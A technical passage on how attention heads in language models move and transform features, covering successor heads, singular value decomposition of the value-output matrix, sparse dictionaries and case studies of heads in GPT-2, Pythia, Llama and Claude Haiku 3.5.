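A linear map can add one because W_OV only has to send each of the ten features to a vector that supports the next class, and a matrix can map ten linearly independent directions to any ten vectors. A head in Pythia-1.4B has 128 value dimensions, which is more than enough for ten features.

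A head needs more than the last digit to increment a numeral, because "32" should lead to "33" and not to "43". A linear map can handle even the step from 39 to 40, where both digits change, if the feature for "thirties" raises the logits of 31 to 40 instead of 30 to 39. For "39", the last digit then raises the logits of numbers ending in 0, the tens digit raises those of 31 to 40, and only 40 gets both increases. Pythia-1.4B's weights may implement this step differently.

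A successor head extracts a feature in the strict sense. It reads a property that "2", "February" and "second" have in common and writes a different one. The features shared across sequences suggest that the matrix doesn't need a separate rule for each word. As with countries and capitals, you can still work backwards from "March" to "February", but "February" isn't the head's main output.

Some copying tests would give such a head a fairly high score. Suppose an idealised W_OV moves each of the ten last-digit features on to the next and leaves the eight features for sequences unchanged. The shift has ten eigenvalues spaced evenly around the unit circle in the complex plane, which add up to zero. The unchanged features contribute eight eigenvalues of 1. The eigenvalue ratio from the copying tests is therefore 8/18, or about 0.44, which looks like partial copying. The diagonal would be positive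 too, because "February" as input gives some support to months in general, including "February" itself. Head 1 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small behaves a little like this. In Lan and colleagues' top-five test it has a copy score of 59% on numerals, although the token it promotes most is usually the next number. For "78", its three most promoted tokens are "79", "80" and "81".

### Base 10 in other models

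Later studies of numbers make the features for the last digit more plausible. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that the input embeddings of numbers follow wave-like patterns, highly consistent across language models. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) describes probes that read a number digit by digit, with the ten values of each digit arranged on a circle. In Llama 3 8B, the probes could also read number words from "zero" to "fifty", which they were not trained on, with a peak accuracy of 68.6%.

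The ten separate classes may be less universal than the period. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares models with different data, architectures, tokenizers and optimisers. All of them had periodic structure, but only some combinations made the classes linearly separable, as a linear probe for the last digit requires. A successor head needs something similar, because W_V can only take linear combinations of its input.

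In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses base 10 even for months. Asked what month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They took the part of the residual stream that holds this sum and inserted it into an ordinary addition prompt. In more than 60% of cases, the model answered with the predicted sum or with that number plus 100, and it never named a month. So months and numerals share a number code in this model, as the features in Pythia-1.4B suggest they do there.

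No successor head does additions such as "six months after August". Feed-forward neurons in layer 18 of Llama do, and the same 28 neurons serve numbers, months, weekdays and hours. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If a number is a point on a circle, adding 1 always means rotating by the same angle. A fixed matrix can do that, so a value matrix is well suited to finding the next month. Adding a second number from the prompt means rotating by an angle that depends on that number, which requires multiplying the two inputs together. W_OV can't multiply two parts of a representation, but Llama's feed-forward networks can.

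### What the ten features don't explain

Features for the last digit (modulo-10 features) predict that attending to "5" supports "6", but not that it favors "8" over "3". Successor heads do favor "8", because they give smaller numbers lower logits than larger ones. Gould and colleagues found that the modulo-10 features don't account for this bias against counting down. Ameisen and Batson also saw the bias in their best head, which almost always suppresses earlier members of the same sequence. The bias is useful for continuing a list, and it must come from something else the head reads or writes.

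The head also contributes less to the final answer than its score suggests. Lan and colleagues first isolated the parts of GPT-2 small that matter for continuing sequences. Removing head 1 in layer 9 from those parts reduced the difference between the logits of the correct next item and the last item in the prompt by 35% for numerals, 28% for number words and 43% for months. Removing the feed-forward network of layer 9 reduced it by more than 90%. In most of their examples, the right answer became the top prediction only after that network, and they suspect that the head mainly boosts the answer or acts as a backup.

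Gould, Ho and colleagues explain the same network differently. In their prompts with days, the head shifted support from the day in the prompt to the next day, so they think its main purpose is to counteract the copying heads. This measure makes it hard to distinguish the two explanations, because lowering the score for "Monday" and raising the score for "Tuesday" both increase the difference between them. In Llama-2-7B, removing the closest equivalent, head 17 in layer 20, reduced the corresponding difference by 57% for numerals, 40% for number words and 27% for months.

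Gould and colleagues also studied the Pythia-1.4B head on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text. The head helped to predict the next number in all 64 numbered lists they checked. On other text, it also helps with acronyms, raises the probability of numbers larger than one mentioned earlier, and copies tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that also has several unrelated behaviours. A fixed W_OV can support such a mixture if ordered tokens and other words lie along different directions, because it can then map each ordered token to the next one in its sequence and copy the other words.

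## Finding the directions a head reads with singular value decomposition

Gould and colleagues found the features for the last digit because they already knew which tokens to study. For most heads, nobody knows in advance what to look for. Singular value decomposition, a standard tool from linear algebra, needs only W_OV. It lists the directions that the head reads in order of strength, each paired with a direction that the head writes. These directions may not match the features a model uses, and the evidence that they do is stronger for W_QK than for W_OV.

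### Splitting W_OV into reads and writes

The decomposition expresses the matrix as a sum:

W_OV = Σ_i ω_i o_i v_i^T

The v_i are vectors of length 1 in the residual stream, all perpendicular to one another, and so are the o_i. The ω_i are positive numbers called singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. For a head in GPT-2 small, the decomposition has at most 64 terms, because W_OV has rank at most 64.

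Every matrix has such a decomposition. W_OV^T W_OV is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors v_i of length 1. Its eigenvalues can't be negative, because v_i^T W_OV^T W_OV v_i is the squared length of W_OV v_i. Call the nonzero eigenvalues ω_i² and define o_i = W_OV v_i / ω_i. Then

o_i · o_j = v_i^T W_OV^T W_OV v_j / (ω_i ω_j) = (ω_j / ω_i) (v_i · v_j)

which is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Any vector x is a combination of these v_i plus a remainder that W_OV sends to zero, so

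W_OV x = Σ_i ω_i (v_i · x) o_i

For each i, then, the head measures how far x extends along v_i, multiplies the result by the gain ω_i, and writes that amount along o_i. Since the o_i are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives the size of what the head writes for x, before attention scales it:

‖W_OV x‖ = √(Σ_i ω_i² (v_i · x)²)

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study which words a head takes the most from. The o_i don't appear in the formula, so they affect the direction of the head's output but not its size. The saliency score in MAPS is the same quantity divided by the length of x.

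A direction's contribution is its gain times the projection of x onto it, so a direction with a large gain can still contribute little. If x has a projection of 20 on a direction with a gain of 0.5, the head writes 10 along the matching o_i. A direction with a gain of 3 adds nothing if x is perpendicular to it.

Since W_OV doesn't depend on the arbitrary basis inside the head, the v_i, o_i and ω_i don't either. The vocabulary table becomes easier to read too, because

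W_U W_OV W_E = Σ_i ω_i (W_U o_i) (v_i^T W_E)

Singular value decomposition replaces the 2.5 billion entries with 64 pairs of lists. In each pair, one list holds a score for each input token and the other holds a score for each output token.

### Why eigenvectors are not enough

An eigenvector of W_OV is a direction that the head reads and writes back, only scaled. Eigenvectors suit a head that copies, but a head that reads one feature and writes another may have no such direction.

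Take the head from the queens and kings example that reads plural, the third coordinate, and writes "plural verb due", the fifth. W_OV has a single nonzero entry, a 1 in the fifth row and third column, and all its eigenvalues are zero. Its singular value decomposition has one term:

v_1 = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), o_1 = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), ω_1 = 1

The decomposition recovers exactly what the head does, including the part that the eigenvalues miss.

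The trace of W_OV shows how the two descriptions are related. It equals the sum of the eigenvalues, and the decomposition gives another expression for it:

Σ_i λ_i = Σ_i ω_i (o_i · v_i)

A direction adds its full gain to the sum if the head copies it, so that o_i = v_i, but adds nothing if o_i is perpendicular to v_i, however large the gain. Comparing each o_i with its v_i therefore shows which directions the head copies, whereas eigenvalue-based copying tests give one number for the whole head.

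### Where the decomposition misleads

Suppose a head reads plural and writes "plural verb due", also copies feminine, and does both with equal gain. The v_i can then be plural and feminine, or they can be (plural + feminine)/√2 and (plural − feminine)/√2 with the written directions mixed in the same way, because both decompositions add up to the same matrix. When two gains are equal, the decomposition determines only the plane that the two directions span. When they are nearly equal, a little noise in the weights can rotate the directions within that plane. According to the documentation for TransformerLens' *SVDInterpreter*, numerical instability makes its results differ between devices.

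Unequal gains don't solve the problem if the features overlap. Suppose a head reads "dog" along d_1 and "cat" along d_2, where the two directions have a cosine of 0.5, and writes each to its own perpendicular direction with a gain of 1. Singular vectors have to be perpendicular, so the decomposition returns d_1 + d_2 and d_1 − d_2, each scaled to length 1, instead of d_1 and d_2. Their gains are √1.5 (about 1.22) and √0.5 (about 0.71). A researcher would find a direction for pets and a direction for dogs as opposed to cats. Both correctly describe the matrix, even though the model represents the two animals along d_1 and d_2.

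A head may also read more features than it has dimensions, but singular value decomposition returns at most 64 directions for a head with 64 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this limit by splitting each weight matrix into pieces that need not be perpendicular and can outnumber its rows and columns. Their method needs training on data, while singular value decomposition needs only the weights.

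The signs of v_i and o_i are also arbitrary, because negating both leaves their product unchanged. When x has a negative projection on v_i, the head writes along −o_i. One singular vector may therefore represent two opposite properties, so researchers need to examine both its positive and negative directions.

The result also depends on how one treats the normalisation before each head. In their supplement, Gentile and colleagues multiply the learned scale into W_V before decomposing it. They also remove the component of W_V along the vector of all ones, because normalisation subtracts the mean and so the head never receives input in that direction.

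### From word lists to channels between heads

Since 2022, researchers have read singular vectors as word lists by multiplying each vector by the unembedding matrix, sorting the vocabulary by the result, and looking for a theme among the top tokens. Campregher and colleagues still used this technique in 2025 to study heads that favour true answers. The default settings of TransformerLens don't reproduce the original lists very well, which also suggests that it matters how the weights are prepared.

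Whether the right singular vectors are the directions a head reads or the ones it writes also depends on the paper's notation. Merullo and colleagues use row vectors, so their right singular vectors are the directions a head writes. Cho and colleagues use notation that matches the formulas above, so theirs are the directions it reads.

Merullo and colleagues used the decomposition to find connections between heads. Besides the two-dimensional signal from a duplicate token head, they studied the signal that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small write for the name movers. They used a composition score to measure how strongly each of the 64 terms ω_i o_i v_i^T of an S-inhibition head connects to the W_QK of a name mover. For head 6 in layer 8, one term scored five standard deviations above the average.

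They then set the gain of the best-connected term to zero and left the other 63 unchanged. This generally reduced the name mover's preference for attending to the correct name by 7% to 14%, though the edit had little effect in one of the four S-inhibition heads. By replacing another head's output with different multiples of a single o_i, they could make the name mover avoid attending to either the first or the second name in the sentence, whatever the names were. That direction therefore encodes a position in a list and no information about the word there.

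The same signal appeared in a task where the model is given a list of objects, then the list with one object missing, and must supply the missing one. Merullo and colleagues raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86% by setting three such directions according to the position of the right answer. With nine or ten objects, the regions of this three-dimensional space that represent different positions began to break up, which may help explain why the model does badly on long lists.

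In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for several functions within one head. They decomposed the query-key, value-output and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small and learned a weight between 0 and 1 for every direction, with a penalty that pushed the weights towards 0. On the missing-name task, removing 91% of the directions lowered accuracy from 79% to 70%. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", removing 97% lowered accuracy from 77% to 75%. On a task of comparing numbers, the share of exact matches was only 33%.

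One name mover has a direction that separates names from verbs, with an average projection of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words like "went" and "gave". Another direction responds to names, usually more strongly at the first mention than at later ones. The direction with the largest singular value responds almost only to the first token of the text, whatever it is, as also happens in other heads.

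The directions with the largest singular values aren't always the most informative. The directions that Ahmad and colleagues selected preserved the model's predictions much better than an equal number of directions with the largest singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* also suggests that small singular values can carry information. It compares the singular values of trained weight matrices with those expected of random matrices, and finds clear departures among the smallest values as well as the largest.

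### Why a singular vector might be a feature

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular vectors correspond to separate functions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) provide one in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, but only for W_QK.

One experiment used a small model in which the features are visible, with 20 features in 10 dimensions and one attention head. The model was trained to represent its inputs accurately, and the head was trained to attend to a token whenever the current token contains feature 0 and the other token contains feature 1. After training, W_QK had one large singular value. Its two singular vectors lined up with features 0 and 1, and the other features had moved to be perpendicular to both. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to recognise,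 all 40 relevant features lined up with singular vectors.

Franco and colleagues also proved a theorem about the case with one pair. Let x_1 be the relevant feature of the current token, and let Σ_X be the sum of d d^T over all features d that this token may contain. After training, the singular vector on that side is proportional to

Σ_X^-1 x_1

If the features are spread evenly over all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector points exactly along the feature. Otherwise the singular vector tilts away from the features that overlap with x_1. GPT-2's features are spread very unevenly, so the researchers fixed the small model's features at similar levels of unevenness and trained only the head. The average cosine between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75.

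Real models don't come with a list of their features, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction. If singular vectors match features, a head that attends to a token because of a few features should get most of its attention score from a few singular vectors. They found this in heads of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M that take part in the missing-name task. In Pythia, one to four singular vectors typically accounted for the score. The effect disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values. The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values.

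None of these experiments involved W_OV. A simple calculation suggests that a similar result could hold there. Suppose x is a sum of features a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + …, where the strengths a_i are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose training pushes the head to write a_1 t, where t is some fixed vector, and to ignore everything else. The matrix with the smallest average squared error is

W_OV = t (C^-1 d_1)^T, where C = Σ_i d_i d_i^T

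provided that C is invertible. The matrix has a single read direction, proportional to C^-1 d_1, which is the formula from the theorem again.

The formula also shows that the direction a head reads can differ from the feature it extracts. In two dimensions, let d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.8, 0.6). Then C^-1 d_1 is (1, −1.33), which is perpendicular to d_2. The head extracts the strength of d_1 without interference from d_2, but its v_1 has a cosine of only 0.6 with d_1. If a head extracts several features, each can appear as a singular vector only if their read directions are nearly perpendicular to each other and the vectors the head writes for them are too. Franco and colleagues saw features become perpendicular in their small model because the model had to represent them accurately. None of these studies tested whether the features that real heads read through W_V also become perpendicular.

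The direct evidence for W_OV consists mostly of examples, and some of the clearest come from Gentile and colleagues, who studied CLIP. Because CLIP maps images and text into one space, they could describe in words what a head writes for an image. The strongest direction that head 8 in layer 23 writes matches "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". For head 7 in layer 22, the best matches are "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". They also retrained the value and output matrices on pictures of flowers, pets and birds, and found that this mainly changed the gains and left the directions largely unchanged.

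### Which words a head takes most from

Cho and colleagues studied whether attention heads in the language model Llama 3.2-1B take more from words that carry more information, such as "Newton" rather than "he".

They measured the information in a word by its effect on the model's answers. They put 800 words into 150 questions with fixed answer options, such as whether a word's gender is male or female. For each question, they compared the model's answer probabilities for each word with the average over all 800 words. They counted a word as informative if it shifted the probabilities a lot on average across the questions. Rare words and the names of famous people tend to score high.

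For each head, they then calculated how strongly a word's residual stream h projects onto the top three read directions:

ω_1 |v_1 · h| + ω_2 |v_2 · h| + ω_3 |v_3 · h|

More informative words tended to score higher, and this link was stronger for the value and key directions than for the query directions. Cho and colleagues conclude that informative words contribute more to other positions. They also found the link in a sample of heads from Llama 3-8B.

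The correlation has other possible explanations. The score isn't corrected for the length of h, so if informative words have longer vectors, they will score higher on almost any direction. The model's normalisation would remove most of that difference before the head reads anything. Rare words also tend to be informative by this measure, so a direction that mainly tracks word frequency would produce the same result. Comparing the result with random directions would help rule out the first explanation, and comparing words of similar frequency would help rule out the second. The score also uses only three directions, although the work on GPT-2 and Pythia suggests that directions with small gains can matter.

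### A head that responds to Christmas and Halloween

To find out what individual directions mean, Cho and colleagues used a method developed for sparse autoencoders. They searched 5 million tokens of the Pile for the places where the residual stream projects most strongly onto a direction. A language model read 16 of these examples and proposed a description. The researchers then tested how well the description distinguished 8 texts that activate the direction from 20 that don't. They measured this with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect selection and 0.143 for random guessing in this test. They did this for both ends of the top three directions of every head.

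Head 25 in layer 11 gave the most striking result:

| Direction of head 25, layer 11 | Description, in short | Gain | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| read by W_V, negative end of v_1 | Christmas and related holidays | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| read by W_V, negative end of v_2 | pumpkin spice and Halloween | 0.63 | 0.96 |

In a text that mentions Halloween and later a pumpkin, the head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween". Cho and colleagues think the head adds Halloween to the meaning of "pumpkin", so that later layers treat the word as a decoration rather than an ordinary vegetable. This would be a good example of feature extraction, since the head would take the holiday from one word and attach it to another. We can't tell from the two read directions whether the head passes the holiday on unchanged, because that depends on o_1 and o_2.

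The high F1 scores are weak evidence that the directions are meaningful. Cho and colleagues point out that this kind of automatic description can produce plausible results for random features. Some texts will lie furthest along a random direction too, and a language model can often find something they share. To show that singular vectors are special, one would have to compare their scores with those of random directions from the same layer.

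Many singular vectors also scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that these vectors may represent abstract functions that a short description of texts can't express. They may equally be mixtures of several features, as in the example with dogs and cats, and the scores don't show which explanation is correct.

The main experiment on this head doesn't test the value directions either. Cho and colleagues set a singular value of W_QK to zero, and the head's attention from "pumpkin" to the earlier text weakened. This shows that the corresponding query and key directions affect where the head attends, but not whether v_2 carries information about Halloween. To test that, one could set ω_2 of W_OV to zero, keep the attention pattern fixed, and check whether the model stops treating the pumpkin as a Halloween pumpkin.

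### Do different heads read different directions?

The v_i of a head span the subspace it reads, so one can also compare heads by how much their subspaces overlap, without naming the directions. If two heads in GPT-2 small each read a random 64-dimensional subspace, a direction from one will on average have 64/768, or one twelfth, of its squared length inside the other's subspace. Heads that split the residual stream into orthogonal subspaces would have zero overlap.

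Bushnaq and colleagues made this comparison in layer 1 of their four-layer model and found that the subspaces the heads read overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly less. These heads are a good test because one piece of the query matrix produces much of the attention to recent tokens across several of them, and removing it greatly reduces that attention in all of them. If these heads also read the same directions, they would collect the same information several times.

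The researchers weighted each direction by how much the residual stream varies along it, because what a head would read from a direction doesn't matter if nothing changes along it. They left out one of the six heads, which barely attends to the previous token. Head 1, which attends to the previous token most, overlapped with heads 0 and 2 about as much as random subspaces would, and much less with the others.

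This result means that the heads mostly read different things. It is much weaker evidence that training has pushed them apart, because random subspaces would have nearly the same low overlap.

The subspaces that these heads write to overlapped about as much as random subspaces, or slightly more. The pattern was similar when heads attended to punctuation and line breaks. They read from fairly different subspaces and wrote to subspaces that were somewhat more similar than chance would predict. All these differences are small and come from one layer of a small model.

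With grouped-query attention, the heads in a group read the same subspace by design. Their singular vectors can still differ, because each head's own W_O determines how strongly the head amplifies each direction in that subspace.

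## Tracing features through a head on real text

The singular vectors of W_OV show which directions a head can read, but whether anything lies along those directions at the positions the head attends to depends on the text and on what earlier layers have stored there. To find out, researchers run the model on text and record the head's attention weights and the features present at each position. They then use W_OV to connect the features at one position to what the head adds at another.

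### Dividing a head's output among features

Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at position j as a sum of features:

x_j = Σ_s a_s d_s + b + ε_j

Here d_s is the direction of feature s, a_s is its strength at this position, b is a constant, and ε_j is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A head that attends from i to j adds A_ij W_OV x_j to the residual stream at i. To see how much this contributes to an output feature t, take the dot product with that feature's direction, d_t. Because W_OV is linear, the result splits into one term for each feature at j,

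A_ij a_s (d_t^T W_OV d_s)

plus a term for b and a term for ε_j.

Suppose a head gives "queens" a weight of 0.5 and writes the feature "plural verb due". Plural has a strength of 3 at "queens", and d_t^T W_OV d_s is 2 for plural, so it contributes 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3. Feminine has a higher strength of 4, but W_OV connects it only weakly to the output feature. If d_t^T W_OV d_s is 0.25 for feminine, it contributes 0.5 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5, and plural accounts for about 86% of the two features' total contribution.

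In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) also multiply this formula by the strength of the output feature. They calculate the result for every head in a layer to see which heads carry the connection between two features.

The factor d_t^T W_OV d_s depends only on the weights and the dictionary, while the other two depend on the text. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) separate the two kinds of factor in a similar way. Their transcoders are wide networks that imitate a feed-forward layer with only a few features active at a time. The method decomposes the feed-forward layers but not attention, so heads only carry information between those layers. If f is the direction that a later transcoder uses to detect a feature, W_OV^T f is the direction that an attended position has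 to contain for the head to activate that feature.

Dunefsky and colleagues use the direction used to detect the output feature, while Kamath and colleagues use the direction that represents it in the reconstruction. The two directions can differ when features overlap, so the two methods may divide the credit differently.

Both methods treat the attention weights as fixed, so they can explain what a head took from a position but not why it attended there. Kamath and colleagues explain the attention separately, by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions.

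### Dictionaries for what the heads collect

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) took each head's weighted sum of value vectors, concatenated the sums from all heads in a layer, and trained a sparse autoencoder to decompose the result. In GPT-2 small, the concatenated vector has 768 numbers.

They stopped before the output matrix so that they could still tell the heads apart. Each feature's direction consists of twelve blocks of 64 numbers, one per head, and the norm of a block indicates how much its head contributes to the feature. Because the joint vector is a weighted sum of the value vectors at earlier positions, they could also trace a feature's activation back to each of those vectors.

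One feature in a two-layer model is active on a token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text. In "blackboard: shared black", it is active at the second "black", and the earlier "board" supplies most of the activation. This is token copying specific to "board". Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features like it, along with features for local context, such as being inside a question, and for broader topics, such as pets.

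They then read the ten features most strongly associated with each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that the other heads, about 90%, do at least two different things. The estimate depends on human judgement and a small sample of features, but they confirmed one case without the dictionary. Head 2 in layer 10 repeats digits from earlier in the text and also helps complete the random-looking characters at the end of web links. Removing its output hurt performance on both tasks more than removing the output of any other head in the layer.

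In the missing-name task with Mary and John, Wang and colleagues had found that some heads write a signal at the second "John" that points to the position of the first one, but they didn't know how the signal represented that position. Using the dictionaries, Kissane and colleagues found three relevant features in layer 5, which respond to whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

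To test this without the dictionary, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts. When those prompts had different names and extra text but kept the name on the same side of "and", 93% of the model's preference for the right name remained. When they differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", 43% remained. Both figures are relative to setting the outputs to zero. So these heads write information about the context of the earlier "John".

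The dictionaries reconstruct the activations only partly. In GPT-2 small, replacing a layer's activations with their reconstruction recovers 76% to 99% of the performance lost by zeroing the layer, depending on the layer. Zeroing a whole layer does a lot of damage, so even 76% leaves a substantial error. The researchers inspected 30 features per layer and could make sense of 80% of them on average.

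### Heads that copy a feature and heads that change it

Kamath and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream at each layer of Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. The number of possible paths through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Connecting only features in neighbouring layers limits each path to at most one head, so the formula can credit individual heads.

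Some heads do copy. In one prompt, the narrator loves visiting Aunt Sally, and the text stops after a second "Aunt", where the model predicts "Sally". The relevant heads connect features for "Sally" at the earlier token to features for saying "Sally" at the second "Aunt". Where these heads attend depends on a more abstract feature, for names of aunts and uncles, which adds to the attention score. When the researchers removed this feature from the heads' keys, the model predicted other typical names for aunts.

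Other heads extract one feature and output a different one. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" ("small"), the model answers "grand". A limited set of heads connects features for smallness at one position to features for largeness at another.

In a less obvious case, the model is asked whether a banana is yellow or, in another version, whether it is red. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits and write a feature for plausible properties. Others attend to it when the colour doesn't fit and write a feature for contradictory statements. The answer depends on the attention weights, which determine which heads read from "banana", while what they read there differs little between the two versions in any way that explains the answer. A description of W_OV alone would therefore miss the comparison between banana and colour, because the value can be the same in both versions.

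Even one connection often involves many heads. In the example with Aunt Sally, the researchers intervened on about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2 with a version trained further to use sparse attention. On average, the sparse version needs 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the connections between features.

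Errors in the dictionary can hide important parts of a computation. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found a "correct answer" feature that attracts the attention of the relevant heads. They couldn't fully trace how the model computes this feature, because the dictionaries failed to reconstruct much of the input from other positions.

### Replacing heads with one-dimensional ones

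*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the attention layer with Lorsa, a substitute layer trained to reproduce its outputs. The version for Llama-3.1-8B has about 32,000 heads per layer instead of 32, with only 128 active at each position. Each head has a single value dimension, so it reads one direction and writes one direction.

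The substitute heads gave a clear example of feature extraction in arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", three of them carry information about 36 to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, so the heads together identify the number even though none of them copies it. A single value dimension can't easily identify every number, so the design makes some split like this likely, but it doesn't require a split into ranges and last digits.

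*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) reports preliminary results from several other decompositions. Multi-token transcoders find features at the attended position and move them with a learned mixture of the model's own attention patterns. The team also trained dictionaries directly on value vectors. A dictionary for the values of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries with the same error, so heads in different layers may take related information.

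| Method | What it decomposes | Source of the attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| transcoders, Dunefsky and colleagues | feed-forward layers | the model |
| attention-output dictionaries, Kissane and colleagues | weighted sums of values from all heads in a layer | the model |
| residual-stream dictionaries, Kamath and colleagues | the residual stream at each layer | the model, with a separate explanation of the scores |
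| value dictionaries, Jermyn and colleagues | value vectors before averaging | none needed |
| multi-token transcoders, Jermyn and colleagues | a layer's mapping from attended positions to outputs | learned mixtures of the model's patterns |
| Lorsa, He and colleagues | the attention layer's output | newly learned |

Several of these methods can make copying look like feature extraction. A head that copies any token needs many value dimensions, but most of these dictionaries allow each feature only one output direction, so they split a general copying head into many narrow features. Lorsa, for example, has separate heads for repeating "ve", surnames and abbreviations. Luger and colleagues point out the same problem for successor heads. Finding narrow features with these methods is therefore weak evidence that the original head is narrow.

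Jermyn and colleagues looked for signs of how many dimensions the original behaviours use. They grouped features that move through the same mixture of heads, since these might be parts of one larger behaviour. The group sizes varied smoothly, which suggests a continuum between passing on one property and passing on almost everything. The researchers had thought they might find many small groups for narrow associations and a few large ones for copying.

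It is also unclear how often a single behaviour is distributed over several heads. According to He and colleagues, about a quarter of their learned units are distributed this way. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Bushnaq and colleagues, who decompose weights instead of activations, also found that the pieces of their small model's attention layers typically span several heads. But Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behaviour is hard to understand in each head and becomes clear only when the heads are viewed together. The other results show only that distributed features fit the data better.

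### HeadVis and Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool for examining heads on a broad range of text, and used it to study several heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. It displays attention patterns and uses a dictionary of 10 million features to explain where a head attends and what it writes. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a public version that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

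One head matches rhymes. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before. The attention score comes mostly from a feature for an "ee" sound at the end of the current line, combined with a feature for a line break after such a sound. The value side is much simpler. It reads a feature for "the current token is a line break" and writes one for "say a line break". The rhyme determines where the head attends, and the head copies the token at that position. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

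A second head had attracted attention because it selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples on ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. It also responds to sentiment classification and to dialogue between two speakers. In all the cases the researchers examined, the value side copies content stored at the attended position. For a multiple-choice question, this content includes the letter of the answer, which need not be the token at that position, so the vocabulary table could easily fail to show this copying.

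The complexity is again in where the head attends. Its keys respond to various features that mark content as relevant, and its queries respond to features indicating that the model is about to produce such content. The "correct answer" feature and other marks of relevance are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them to similar directions. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they are not fully convinced because they examined only a handful of examples and have no precise description to test on all of its behaviour.

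These two heads are evidence against a simple version of the claim that heads extract features instead of copying tokens. A head can respond to a property as abstract as rhyme or relevance without passing that property on. Finding out what it passes on requires looking at the value side, which makes a fairly direct copy in these two heads. In the same model, the value side of the heads for opposites does not make such a direct copy.

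A third head has three unrelated behaviours. An earlier study found that the head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". These three behaviours account for most of the examples the researchers looked at.

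The head's outputs for the three behaviours point in different directions, so later layers can distinguish them. A single neuron in a feed-forward network can't do this, because its output always lies along one direction. For the behaviour with years, attributions suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

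Luger and colleagues identified these behaviours by looking at which tokens the head connects. To check whether the head's activations also separate them, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs all showed separate clusters. Such plots can mislead, because a direction with a lot of variation may not affect the attention score, and two behaviours may differ only along directions that the plot leaves out. For the answer-selection head, the plots showed a single cloud, which didn't settle whether it had one behaviour or several. The researchers use these plots only to suggest hypotheses.

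### A Zambian feature on the word "a"

One of the two heads in the study's last case seemed to attend between places and people, but the researchers couldn't work out its rule from ordinary text. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in a certain country, although one city isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city.

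This rule explained only part of the head's behaviour on ordinary text. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others had no odd one out. A score of 98% on constructed sentences therefore doesn't guarantee a good description of what a head does in general.

In one puzzling example, a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Attribution showed that a feature for Zambia was active at "a". The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The researchers then found a head in an earlier layer that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes the same Zambian features that the later head responds to.

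In a test of this explanation, replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the later head's attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, so the attention depended on the particular country as well as on whether it matched.

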